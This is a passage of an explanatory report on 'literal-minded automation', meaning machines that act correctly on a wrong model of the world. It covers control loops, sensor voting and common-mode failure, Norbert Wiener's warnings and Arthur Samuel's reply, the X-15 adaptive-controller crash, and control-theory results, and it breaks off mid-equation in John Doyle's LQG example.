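# Literal-minded automation: seventy-five years of warnings about machines that cannot tell when their model of the world is wrong

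## What literal-minded automation means

Literal-minded automation is a term from safety research for a machine or program that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system correctly carries out instructions suited to the situation its model describes, which can do harm if the actual situation is different. The idea applies to thermostats, autopilots, drug-infusion pumps and share-trading programs, and in recent years to systems that learn from data or run on language models. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of literal-minded machines around 1950, and researchers in several fields have repeated the warning since.

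The present definition comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. David Woods gave an early version, called "Norbert's Contrast", in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002). It holds that artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", whereas people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. The later version, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) by Sidney Dekker and Woods, drops the comparison with people. It describes the risk that a system does what is "right" according to its model when the real world differs from that model. This narrower wording is easier to apply, because an engineer can list what a machine's model can represent and then look for real situations that the list leaves out.

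A "world model" here is whatever a machine uses to represent its surroundings, whether that is a set of equations, a stored assumption, a sensor value that the program treats as true, or patterns learned from data. Every model leaves things out, usually without harm. A model-world mismatch is a difference between the model and the world that is large enough to make the machine's action wrong.

### The control loop

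Most automation that acts on the physical world works in a loop. A sensor measures something about the plant, which is what control engineers call the thing being controlled, such as a room, a boiler or an aircraft. The measurement updates the world model. A decision rule compares the model with a goal and selects an action, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a heating element) carries it out. The action changes the plant, and the loop repeats when the sensor measures that change.

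The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson bases a theory of accidents on this loop. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she points out that the model inside a piece of software may be only a few variables. The decision rule has no contact with the plant except through those variables. They can be wrong from the start because the designers assumed something false, or become wrong later because feedback is incorrect, missing or delayed.

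NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its computer acted on false input. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial by Leveson's MIT colleague John Thomas, the lander's legs unfolded as planned during the descent. The movement shook the footpad sensors, which sent the computer a momentary signal, as their specification allowed. The program treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives the height at that moment as 40 metres. The lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

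The same effect can occur when every sensor reads correctly, if the designers did not anticipate the conditions. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, and its wheels hydroplaned. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the software treated the aircraft as on the ground only when the wheels carried 6.3 tons. Reverse thrust was therefore unavailable for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons, which fits landings better but is still an assumption about them.

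Information can also become outdated. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, tests had once shown that a catalyst did not react with the liquid ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. When operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene during a restart in 2014, the two substances reacted and the reactor exploded. As Leveson stresses, it was the designers and operators who held the outdated belief, so people can have outdated models too. The automation also contributed, because a protective system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, and this trapped the gas that was building up the pressure.

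### A heater with its sensor out of the window

An invented example shows the mechanism in numbers. An electric heater aims for 20 °C and delivers 200 watts for every degree by which its sensor reads below that:

power in watts = 200 × (20 − reading), or zero if the reading is above 20.

Suppose that it is 5 °C outdoors and that the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. With the sensor on the wall, the room settles at 15 °C, where the heater puts in 1,000 watts and 1,000 watts leak out. (A rule this simple always stops short of its target in cold weather.)

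Now suppose the sensor falls out of the window and hangs by its cable, where it reads 5 °C. The error is 15 degrees, so the heater delivers 3,000 watts, and the room warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it, at 35 °C. The sensor correctly measures the outdoor temperature, and the arithmetic is right. If the room really were at 5 °C, 3,000 watts would be the proper response.

The fall has also broken the feedback loop, in which extra heat raised the sensor's reading and so lowered the heater's power. With the sensor outside, the heater can't change the reading, so it keeps running at 3,000 watts for as long as the weather stays the same.

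The controller cannot detect any of this because its world model is a single number, which stands for the temperature of the room. A cold room and a sensor in the garden both produce the number 5, so a fixed rule gives the same output for both. The controller has no variable that could record that the sensor is outside. Finer arithmetic or a more accurate thermometer would not help. The engineer has to add something that lets the controller distinguish the two situations.

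### Extra sensors and voting

A second sensor can help the controller detect a fault. If one sensor reads 5 °C and the other 35 °C, something is wrong, but the controller cannot tell from the readings which one to discard. The first sensor may be hanging outside, or the second may be lying against the heating element. The controller can switch off the heater and sound an alarm, which is sensible on a mild day, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down in the same way.

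With a third sensor the controller can take a vote. Readings of 35, 35 and 5 give a majority for 35, and the heater stays off. The idea is an old one in computing. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credit it to the mathematician John von Neumann and work out what it gains for computer modules. Let R be the probability that one module works throughout a mission. The voting trio survives if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly one fails, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

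3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.9 this is 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Below R = 0.5 voting lowers reliability, and three modules that each work 40 per cent of the time form a trio that works 35 per cent of the time. Because parts wear out, even a good module's reliability falls below 0.5 if the mission lasts long enough. NASA engineers rated the voting logic in the Saturn V rocket's computer about twenty times as reliable as a single unit over 250 hours, but less reliable than a single unit on longer missions. The voting logic used roughly three and a half times as many components.

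The formula also assumes that the voter is perfect and, as Lyons and Vanderkulk state, that the three modules fail independently. Suppose two of the heater's sensors hang from the same curtain rail and the rail comes down. The readings are now 5, 5 and 35, so the vote discards the only useful one and the heater delivers 3,000 watts as before. If the rail has a 5 per cent chance of falling over the winter, the trio's reliability drops from 0.972 to about 0.923. Most of the remaining risk comes from the rail, and better sensors cannot bring the total below 5 per cent.

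Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In 1994, Lala and Harper wrote in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* that it was the main way well-designed redundant computers still failed, and that redundancy "offers little if any assistance" against it. One remedy is to make the copies different. The Space Shuttle carried a fifth computer with the same hardware as the other four but software written by a separate team. This guards against a programming error common to the four, but gives much less protection against a mistake about the flight that both teams share.

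Other checks also let the heater's controller detect some mismatches, but each adds an assumption that the controller does not check. For example, the controller could compare its reading with a prediction and raise an alarm if an hour at full power has not warmed the sensor. Control engineers call this a residual test. The prediction relies on an assumed rate of warming for the room, and an open door would also set off the alarm.

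The definition works better as a question about a particular system than as a yes-or-no label, which would fit every machine and person because all checking stops somewhere. The question is which mismatches the system can detect and what it does in the ones it cannot. People often do well by that standard because they have information from outside the loop. Anyone sitting in the room at 35 °C feels the heat and can go and look for the sensor. But people are not a guaranteed safeguard. At Moerdijk, the operators took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal start-up because everyone involved believed a runaway reaction was impossible.

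### Wrong model, wrong goal, broken part

People often confuse three kinds of failure that need different repairs. The heater can fail in all three ways, in the same weather and with the same result. In the first, the sensor is outside the window. In the second, the sensor is on the wall, but the owner wants a frost guard of 50 °F (10 °C) and has typed 50 into the heater, which works in Celsius. In the third, the sensor and the target are both correct, but a switch has jammed with the heating element at 3,000 watts.

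| Failure | Sensor reads | Target | Rule calls for | Heater delivers | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model: sensor outside | 5 °C | 20 °C | 3,000 W | 3,000 W | 35 °C |
| Wrong goal: mistyped target | 35 °C | 50 °C | 3,000 W | 3,000 W | 35 °C |
| Broken part: jammed switch | 35 °C | 20 °C | 0 W | 3,000 W | 35 °C |

Only the sensor outside is a case of literal-mindedness in the sense used here. The distinction follows from requirements for control that Thomas takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby: a controller needs a suitable goal, a model of the system, a way to find out the system's state and the power to change it. With the mistyped target, the controller has an accurate figure for the room but works toward a goal that nobody wants. The jammed switch takes away the power to act, so the controller's command has no effect even though its figure and goal are right. The fallen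 sensor removes the way to find out the state, and the model goes wrong as a result.

By "automation failure", people usually mean that a part broke, and traditional safety engineering concentrated on broken parts. Leveson distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from those in which working components interact badly, and puts most software-related accidents in the second group. A valve's safety depends on the plant around it, so testing the valve alone can establish only its reliability. Mars Polar Lander would have passed a part-by-part inspection, because its legs, sensors and program all did what their specifications required.

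The categories overlap. A broken sensor can supply the false reading that makes a model wrong, so one accident can involve both a broken part and a wrong model. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, a problem that *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) raises about the whole notion of automation failure. When the heater's sensor fell, nothing failed if "the automation" means only the controller, but a part broke if it includes the clip that held the sensor to the wall. Both descriptions are true, but the narrower one lets a manufacturer say the automation is sound even though the room is at 35 °C.

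### Authority and observability

In the phrase "wrong, strong, and silent", "strong" and "silent" name the conditions that turn a mismatch between a machine's model and the world into an accident. "Strong" refers to the machine's authority, meaning how far and how strongly it may act without a person's approval. "Silent" refers to low observability, a human factors term meaning that people cannot easily see what the automation is doing or will do next.

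Both matter more for a wrong model than for the other two failures because a wrong model produces no sign of error inside the machine. A program can detect the jammed switch because the controller calls for no heat and the room stays hot. Anyone can read the mistyped target on the dial. But when the sensor is outside, all the values in the controller agree with one another. Unless the designers have added a check that happens to cover the case, a person has to discover the mismatch in time.

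Damage grows faster when the automation has more authority, and people take longer to notice it when observability is poor. A heater limited to 1,500 watts would warm the room to 20 °C and no further, even with its sensor out of the window. But on a night of −15 °C, the same limit would leave the room at freezing point even with the sensor in place. An informative display also helps and has less of a drawback. If the panel shows "sensor 5 °C, heating at 3,000 watts", a person in the overheated room can see what has happened, which a single green light marked "on" would not show. The person still needs a working switch and enough time to reach it. Dekker and Woods's main case is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which strong automation acted on a false reading and the pilots had very little time or means to stop it.

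## Norbert Wiener's warnings, 1948 to 1964

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He set out the subject in a technical book in 1948, and until his death in 1964 he wrote and lectured for general audiences about the harm that automatic machines might do. When he called a machine "literal-minded", he was usually writing about goals. Such a machine delivers what its owner asked for, which may not be what the owner wanted. This report's definition concerns a wrong model of the world instead. Wiener came closest to that in passages on games and war, and the problem was already present in the mathematics of his wartime work.

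### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so gunners have to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. During the Second World War Wiener developed a mathematical theory to predict this from the aircraft's recent track. Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener* lists the theory as a classified report in 1942 and a book in 1949. The book's title refers to "stationary time series", which are records of measurements over time whose statistics stay the same throughout. For a gunner, this means assuming that tracks recorded last month are a fair guide to how pilots will fly tonight.

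A stripped-down example shows what depends on the assumption. Let x be the aircraft's sideways distance from its average course, and let ρ be the correlation between x now and x 20 seconds later, when the shell arrives. Suppose the predictor multiplies the present x by a constant a. Its mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance of x, is

1 − 2aρ + a²,

which is smallest when a = ρ. If past tracks give ρ = 0.8, the best constant is 0.8 and the error is 0.36 of the variance. For aircraft that typically stray 100 metres from their course, the typical (root-mean-square) miss is then 60 metres. A gun that always aimed at the average course would typically miss by 100.

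Now the pilots start to weave, so that an aircraft on the right of its course is usually on the left 20 seconds later, and ρ becomes −0.8. The predictor still multiplies by 0.8, and the typical miss grows to 171 metres. The gunners would do better to ignore the predictor and aim at the average course. The position readings and the arithmetic are correct, but the constant 0.8 describes how the pilots flew before they began to weave.

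Wiener's full method weighs the whole recorded track instead of one reading and filters out noise, but it takes its weights from the same kind of correlation. A crew that logged its misses could discover the change with a residual test, which compares the actual misses of 171 metres with the expected 60. The crew would have to fire enough shells to rule out bad luck.

### Dubarle's objection

Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's 1948 book in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 and asked what would happen if someone applied this kind of prediction to a whole society. Wiener (1950) quotes the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers that he revised in 1954.

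Dubarle imagines a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information on production, markets and public opinion, work out the most probable development and determine the best decision for the state. He cites the anti-aircraft predictor as evidence that a machine can deal in probabilities, but he doubts that this success would carry over to politics. He argues that human affairs resemble games with incompletely defined rules, and that the rules are "functions of the time", changing with the situations the game produces and with the players' reactions to each result. His example is the Gallup Poll, which had wrongly forecast Harry Truman's defeat in the American presidential election the month before.

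This is a harder version of the problem of the weaving pilots. The correlation that the machine relies on keeps changing, partly because people respond to what the machine does. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the older data describe behavior that people have since abandoned.

Dubarle saw only two conditions that could make the predictions stable. Either most players are ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or they are willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. Engineers normally fix a mismatch between a model and the world by improving the model, but in both of Dubarle's cases the population becomes simple enough to fit the model. Wiener thought this was the real danger. He considered the governing machine far too crude to take power by itself, since it "cannot yet take into account the vast range of probability" in human life, but he expected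 people to use such machines, or political techniques just as narrow, to control others.

### What Wiener meant by "literal-minded"

A few pages later in the revised book, Wiener makes his famous statement that a decision-making machine, "if it does not possess the power of learning, will be completely literal-minded". This wording can be securely dated only to 1954, because the historian Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, notes that the revision differs significantly from the 1950 edition. The theme is older. Sueiro Bal describes a 1950 lecture in which Wiener moved from anti-aircraft ballistics through automatic safety systems to the worship of gadgets and the story of the monkey's paw.

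Wiener returned to that story, by W. W. Jacobs, for the rest of his life. A father acquires a dried monkey's paw that grants wishes and asks it for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company offers £200 as consolation. The paw makes no mistake about the facts and grants the wish as worded, but the father did not think to add that his son should live. Of the heater's three possible failures, this resembles the mistyped target, not the sensor hanging out of the window. Wiener's advice in the same passage also concerns goals. He says people should not let a machine decide their conduct unless they have examined the laws of its action and found its principles acceptable.

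In 1954 he applied the phrase only to machines that cannot learn. He compared a learning machine to the djinnee in the bottle, which is under no obligation to decide as its owner would have done. Ten years later Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, dropped the exemption and wrote that automation "in which the devices learn" would probably be literal-minded too. His reason was that a game-playing machine learns by adjusting itself toward a fixed test of success, and nothing outside the test affects the adjustment. A machine that learns to win a war game will seek victory as the rules define it, even if its own side dies out, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition. (Whether learning cures literal-mindedness about the world, as opposed to goals, became a practical question with machine learning.)

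The best-known statement of the argument is Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. Wiener considers machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in before they finish. With such a machine, he writes, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he may be bankrupt.

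Wiener treats the factory as another badly worded wish, but a wrong model could produce the same heap of bottles. Suppose the owner had asked for maximum profit, and the program still used a demand figure of 10,000 bottles a week after customers had cut their orders to 4,000. The goal would be right, but the demand figure would be wrong. Rewording the instruction, which would fix Wiener's factory, wouldn't help here, because the program would need current figures from the sales office. Wiener didn't distinguish between a badly worded goal and a wrong model, which is one reason later authors could take his phrase and give it a different meaning.

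### Checkers, war games and the relevant past

In the second edition of his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Wiener claimed that the social dangers of automata had "risen well above the horizon". By then he had a working example of a learning machine to discuss, the checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM had written.

Wiener explains the method in *God and Golem, Inc.* The machine scores each legal move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then plays the move with the highest score. His sample weights for those three features are 10, 3 and 2 in one version and 9, 4 and 4 in another, and the difference can change the machine's choice. In an invented example, one move has feature values of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 1 and 2. The first set of weights scores them 20 and 17, while the second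 scores them 18 and 21, so the machine switches to the second move. To learn, the machine goes back over finished games and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses.

According to the 1960 article, 10 to 20 hours of play and training were enough for such programs to beat the people who wrote them, but the programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Wiener blames their use of the same strategy throughout the game. Direct attack is sensible in the middle of the game, but when few pieces remain, the main problem is moving into position, and the mid-game weights no longer fit.

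This passage is among the closest in Wiener's writing to the present definition. The machine has the right goal, since its owner wants it to win, and it has a correct record of where every piece stands. But its scoring rule depends on an assumption about what matters in a position, and that assumption fails when the board is nearly empty. More practice with a single set of weights would only find a compromise between the end game and the play before it. Wiener suggests a second search for a policy that suits the end game, which would work, but only because a person has already noticed that the end game is different.

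In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener also remarks that a poor choice of opponents could more or less ruin a good chess machine that learns from play, and he recommends a wide variety of strong players.

Wiener was particularly worried about war, because he thought governments would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. In his 1960 article, he argues that nobody could train such a machine on real experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons change so fast that the lessons would be out of date before anyone had collected them. The machine would have to learn from war games instead. Wiener warns that if the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but sacrifice the nation.

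The war machine can fail because its goal is wrong or because its model of war is wrong, and Wiener gives more space to the second problem in *God and Golem, Inc.* He writes that war games have always lagged behind the facts. Armies used to correct for this by consulting veterans who had fought under similar conditions, but no one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. He adds that the guesses in the games were unlikely to be neutral, because generals, admirals and missile companies all had reasons to prefer a low estimate of the damage.

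In a related but less noticed passage of the 1960 article, Wiener observes that a good chess player judges not only which policies have won in the past but also how much of the past still counts, since old games lose their value as the theory of chess develops. He places this judgment on a level above strategy, with further levels above it, and thinks that searching for the best policy on all levels at once would lead only to confusion. A machine that revises its weights from past games therefore still depends on someone to decide which games to include. The anti-aircraft predictor likewise depends on someone to decide which tracks to use for the correlation.

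Wiener found the problem outside games as well. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he complains that economists fit precise formulas to figures whose meaning keeps changing. Steel production figures, for example, change in significance with every new way of making steel and every substitute for it. He estimates that the rules of the economy change in important ways about every ten years. He also predicts that a diagnostic machine with a "closed, permanent policy" would sooner or later cause many deaths. He does not develop this example, but it fits his other arguments, since a fixed policy would not adjust to changes in medicine and patients.

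### Speed and the ataxia analogy

Wiener did not think that an off switch answered these worries. He argues in the 1960 article that people can in principle criticise any machine, but that the criticism is useless if it arrives after the machine has finished. He gives the example of a driver who may hit a wall before he has time to react to seeing it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 42 metres in a second and a half, so a driver who takes that long to react to an obstacle 40 metres ahead hits it before he can brake.

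Wiener then argues that someone in charge of a fast machine is like a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he no longer senses his body's position and cannot tell which muscles to tighten. Similarly, the machine's switch works, but nobody knows when it is time to use it. *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), a magazine article with the same title as his book, had described the healthy case, in which a person reaching for a pencil needs continuous feedback, conscious or not, on how far the hand still has to go.

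The argument is that intervention succeeds only if someone can notice the trouble, decide what to do and do it before the machine does the damage. A switch within easy reach shortens only the last step. The argument therefore applies even to a slow machine such as the bottle factory. The owner could stop production on any afternoon, but he loses half a year because the information reaches him late. Wiener notes that the difficulty arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

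With the ataxia analogy, Wiener anticipated what human factors researchers later called low observability. He saw that programming contributes to the problem, because designers and operators lose track of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. A better display could show the operator the result sooner, but it might not explain how the machine reached it.

His practical preference was for machines that people can check along the way. In ordinary life, he writes in *God and Golem, Inc.*, people reach a goal by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected, and they turn back when the two disagree. A machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished takes this opportunity away. He would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells, he adds, unless it had a handle by which he could take control before it hit a tree. (In the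 car, at least, he could see the tree.)

### Gadget worship

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener blames engineers and managers he calls gadget worshipers for handing serious decisions to such machines. Gadget worshipers admire machines for their speed, accuracy and obedience, and are impatient with people for lacking these qualities. Wiener also suspects them of wanting to escape blame by leaving dangerous decisions to a device that seems objective. He compares this to the custom of issuing some blank cartridges to a firing squad so that no one knows who fired the fatal shot.

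He was also sceptical of "failsafe" devices, which engineers design so that a breakdown does no harm. A failing pump, for example, should empty itself rather than burst. He accepted the technique for dangers that engineers already understood, but thought it of little value against a danger nobody had recognised.

U.S. News & World Report published *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, about three weeks before he died. Asked whether people were using computers intelligently, he said they were in 10 per cent of cases. He gave no evidence for the figure, and it is best read as an expression of irritation. He was more precise about nuclear war. He wanted systems that would tell people what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and when not to push it. The machine's model would be no more reliable, but it would have less authority because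 a person could reject a bad forecast before anyone acted on it.

Wiener recommended a human critic for translation too, at least at first. He also proposed a partial check in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish and a separate machine translates it back, so an English reader can compare the result with the original. He called the test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines with the same mistaken dictionary entry could pass it, which would be another common-mode failure.

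### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had used as evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960, adding "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. He argued that a machine is not a genie, because it has no will and, apart from malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. A program may change its own rules, and even its way of changing them, but only after someone has told it how. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, networks of artificial neurons, which might behave unpredictably and dangerously because nobody would know their internal connections. He thought the networks of his day were too small to be a threat.

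The reply is effective against some of what Wiener wrote. In 1954 he treated the novelist Samuel Butler's vision of machines conquering mankind as a figure of speech, but in the 1960 article he wrote that the catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer" and compared capable machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. That comparison suggests a machine with wishes of its own, and a program that adjusts the weights in a checkers score is no evidence of that.

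But the monkey's paw and the bottle factory can both do harm without having a will. Wiener's warning about purposes starts from Samuel's main premise, that a machine does only what people have instructed it to do. The heater with its sensor out of the window also follows its instructions exactly. The two men largely agreed on responsibility. Samuel attributed the machine's intentions to the programmer, and Wiener insisted that nobody could pass responsibility for a decision to a machine.

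Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about whether a programmer can foresee what a machine will do. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener grants that in one sense the programmer has built in everything the machine does. But he argues that if Samuel had foreseen all of its habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him fairly consistently. This evidence is weaker than Wiener suggests. Samuel was no checkers expert, as Wiener admits, and he began to win again after some instruction and practice. A program can also beat its author just by calculating further ahead, without developing any habit he hadn't foreseen.

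Even so, Samuel's answer does not address the argument from speed. Given enough time, he may well have been able to trace any move back to rules he had written. But a person supervising a fast machine needs to know what it is about to do while there is still time to stop it, and an explanation that takes a week to work out comes too late.

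## Controllers with a wrong model of what they control, 1967 to 1994

The anti-aircraft predictor failed when pilots changed how they flew, because its constant stayed the same. Autopilot designers had a similar problem in the early 1950s. According to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, a control engineer at the University of Illinois, fixed settings did not suffice over the widening range of altitudes and speeds. Engineers therefore tried adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings in flight. One of these contributed to a fatal crash in 1967. Over the next three decades, control theorists worked out how wrong a model can be before a controller becomes dangerous, and how far measurements can reveal the error.

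### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 13.7 kilometres, and it could climb to 108 kilometres, where there is almost no air. In dense air a small movement of the tail turned the aircraft sharply, but near the top of the climb the same movement did almost nothing. The controller's gain, how far it moved the tail for a given error in the aircraft's rotation, therefore had to increase as the air thinned and decrease as it thickened.

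Two of the three X-15s used gains that the pilot selected. The third had an adaptive controller from Honeywell, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. A simple formula converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared the desired rate with the actual rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail accordingly. A high gain makes an aircraft follow the formula closely, but above a critical value the corrections overshoot and the aircraft oscillates. The MH-96 raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

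With this method, the designers did not need accurate figures for the aircraft's aerodynamics. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could have flown it unaided, but pilots still rated its handling with the MH-96 as acceptable. On the real aircraft, they coated one side of the tail with about 1.3 centimetres of experimental material, and the handling did not change. In both cases, the controller corrected for a mismatch between the model and the aircraft without anyone having to notice it.

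The method still assumed that a small oscillation means the gain is too low and a large one means it is too high. NASA found that this assumption often failed in flight. Play in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation, so the gain drifted too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could look like oscillation and lower the gain when the pilot needed it. The worst case was saturation, in which commands exceed what the equipment can deliver. A large command could saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the gain computer measured, so the computer raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces could move at only 26 degrees a second, so they fell behind the commands, and the delay made the oscillation worse. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights pitch commands used all the available movement,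 leaving the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

Pilots also had trouble seeing what the MH-96 was doing. They generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the changing gain compensated for the fault. Some were uncomfortable that the controller cancelled the small trim changes that normally confirm the flaps or landing gear have moved.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a second-by-second account. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments, and Adams later reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft's heading drifted. He switched to manual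 control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft outside the atmosphere, while his main attitude display was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally. His control movements suggest that he read the display as if it were in its usual mode.

At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the tail from one end of its travel to the other at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

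The MH-96 contributed more to the last stage of the accident than to its beginning. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the limit cycle, and think Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor, and think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes electrical, control and instrument failures that together affected the aircraft and the pilot's decisions.

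Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, tried to reproduce the loss of control in a simulation. They had no flight recordings, so they reconstructed the events from radio transcripts and modelled the MH-96 from published descriptions. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and entered a spinning dive, and the gain system went into a limit cycle. They then simulated the same fault with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe.

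That conclusion is too strong, because the simulation shows only that one assumed fault could have produced much of what happened. Dydek and colleagues say that it did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the pilot's recovery from the spin. The real electrical disturbance also ended before the break-up, whereas the simulated loss was permanent. The modern controller also had the advantage of meeting a kind of fault that its designers had provided for, since its equations allow for a loss of control effectiveness and include the limits of the tail's movement. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) describe more cautiously how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

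### The good regulator theorem

Three years after the crash, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as proof that a controller needs a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they state that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates or, roughly, that it must have a matching structure.

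In the proof, the system is in some state, the regulator chooses an action, and a fixed table gives the outcome of each combination. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is higher when the outcomes are less predictable. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes chooses an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. If A is at least as common as B overall, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing the action that leads to A in that state. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but the simplest such regulator always uses the same one. It therefore follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby count a regulator with such a rule as a model of the system.

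The room in the earlier heater example loses 100 watts per degree, so a regulator that measures the outdoor temperature can hold the room at 20 °C with a three-line rule: 0 watts when it is 20 °C outside, 1,500 watts at 5 °C and 3,000 watts at −10 °C. This rule is a model of the room in the theorem's sense. If the owner insulates the walls so that the room loses only 50 watts per degree, the same rule heats it to 35 °C when it is 5 °C outside and to 50 °C when it is −10 °C. The rule still models the room as it was before the insulation, and the theorem includes no step in which the regulator could detect this. Its proof assumes that the table of outcomes is correct and that the regulator has correct information about the system's state.

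John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, argued in 2021 that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. The model in the theorem is only a rule from states to actions, and a regulator that already knows the state has little need to represent anything. If one action gives the same outcome in every state, the simplest good regulator always takes that action and contains no information about the system. The measure of success is also odd, since a heater that kept the room at exactly 35 °C in all weather would count as perfect because the temperature would have zero entropy.

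Defenders can reply that the theorem is an early statement of an idea that later work made precise. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reinterprets it using more recent information theory and nonlinear dynamics. In control theory, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a stricter result in 1976. They showed that to cancel a certain kind of disturbance completely, even when the plant differs slightly from its description, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The main limitation for literal-minded automation remains, because all these results concern what a controller must contain to work well. A controller can contain a detailed model and still have no way to tell that the plant has changed.

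### Optimal for the assumed model

By the 1970s many engineers were designing controllers by the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method. The model is a set of linear equations, the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares, and the noise follows the Gaussian bell curve. In an LQG controller, a Kalman filter runs the model alongside the plant and corrects its estimates whenever the sensor reading differs from the prediction. A regulator then calculates the command from those estimates. If the model is right, no other controller achieves a lower expected value for the sum of squares.

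Engineers already knew that if the regulator measures every variable directly, the loop remains stable when the plant responds half as strongly as the model predicts, or any number of times more strongly. In 1978 John Doyle, who was working for Honeywell, showed that an LQG controller guarantees no such margin for error once it has to estimate some of the variables. The full abstract of his note is "There are none."

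His proof is an example with two variables, x₁ and x₂, and a command u:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m·u

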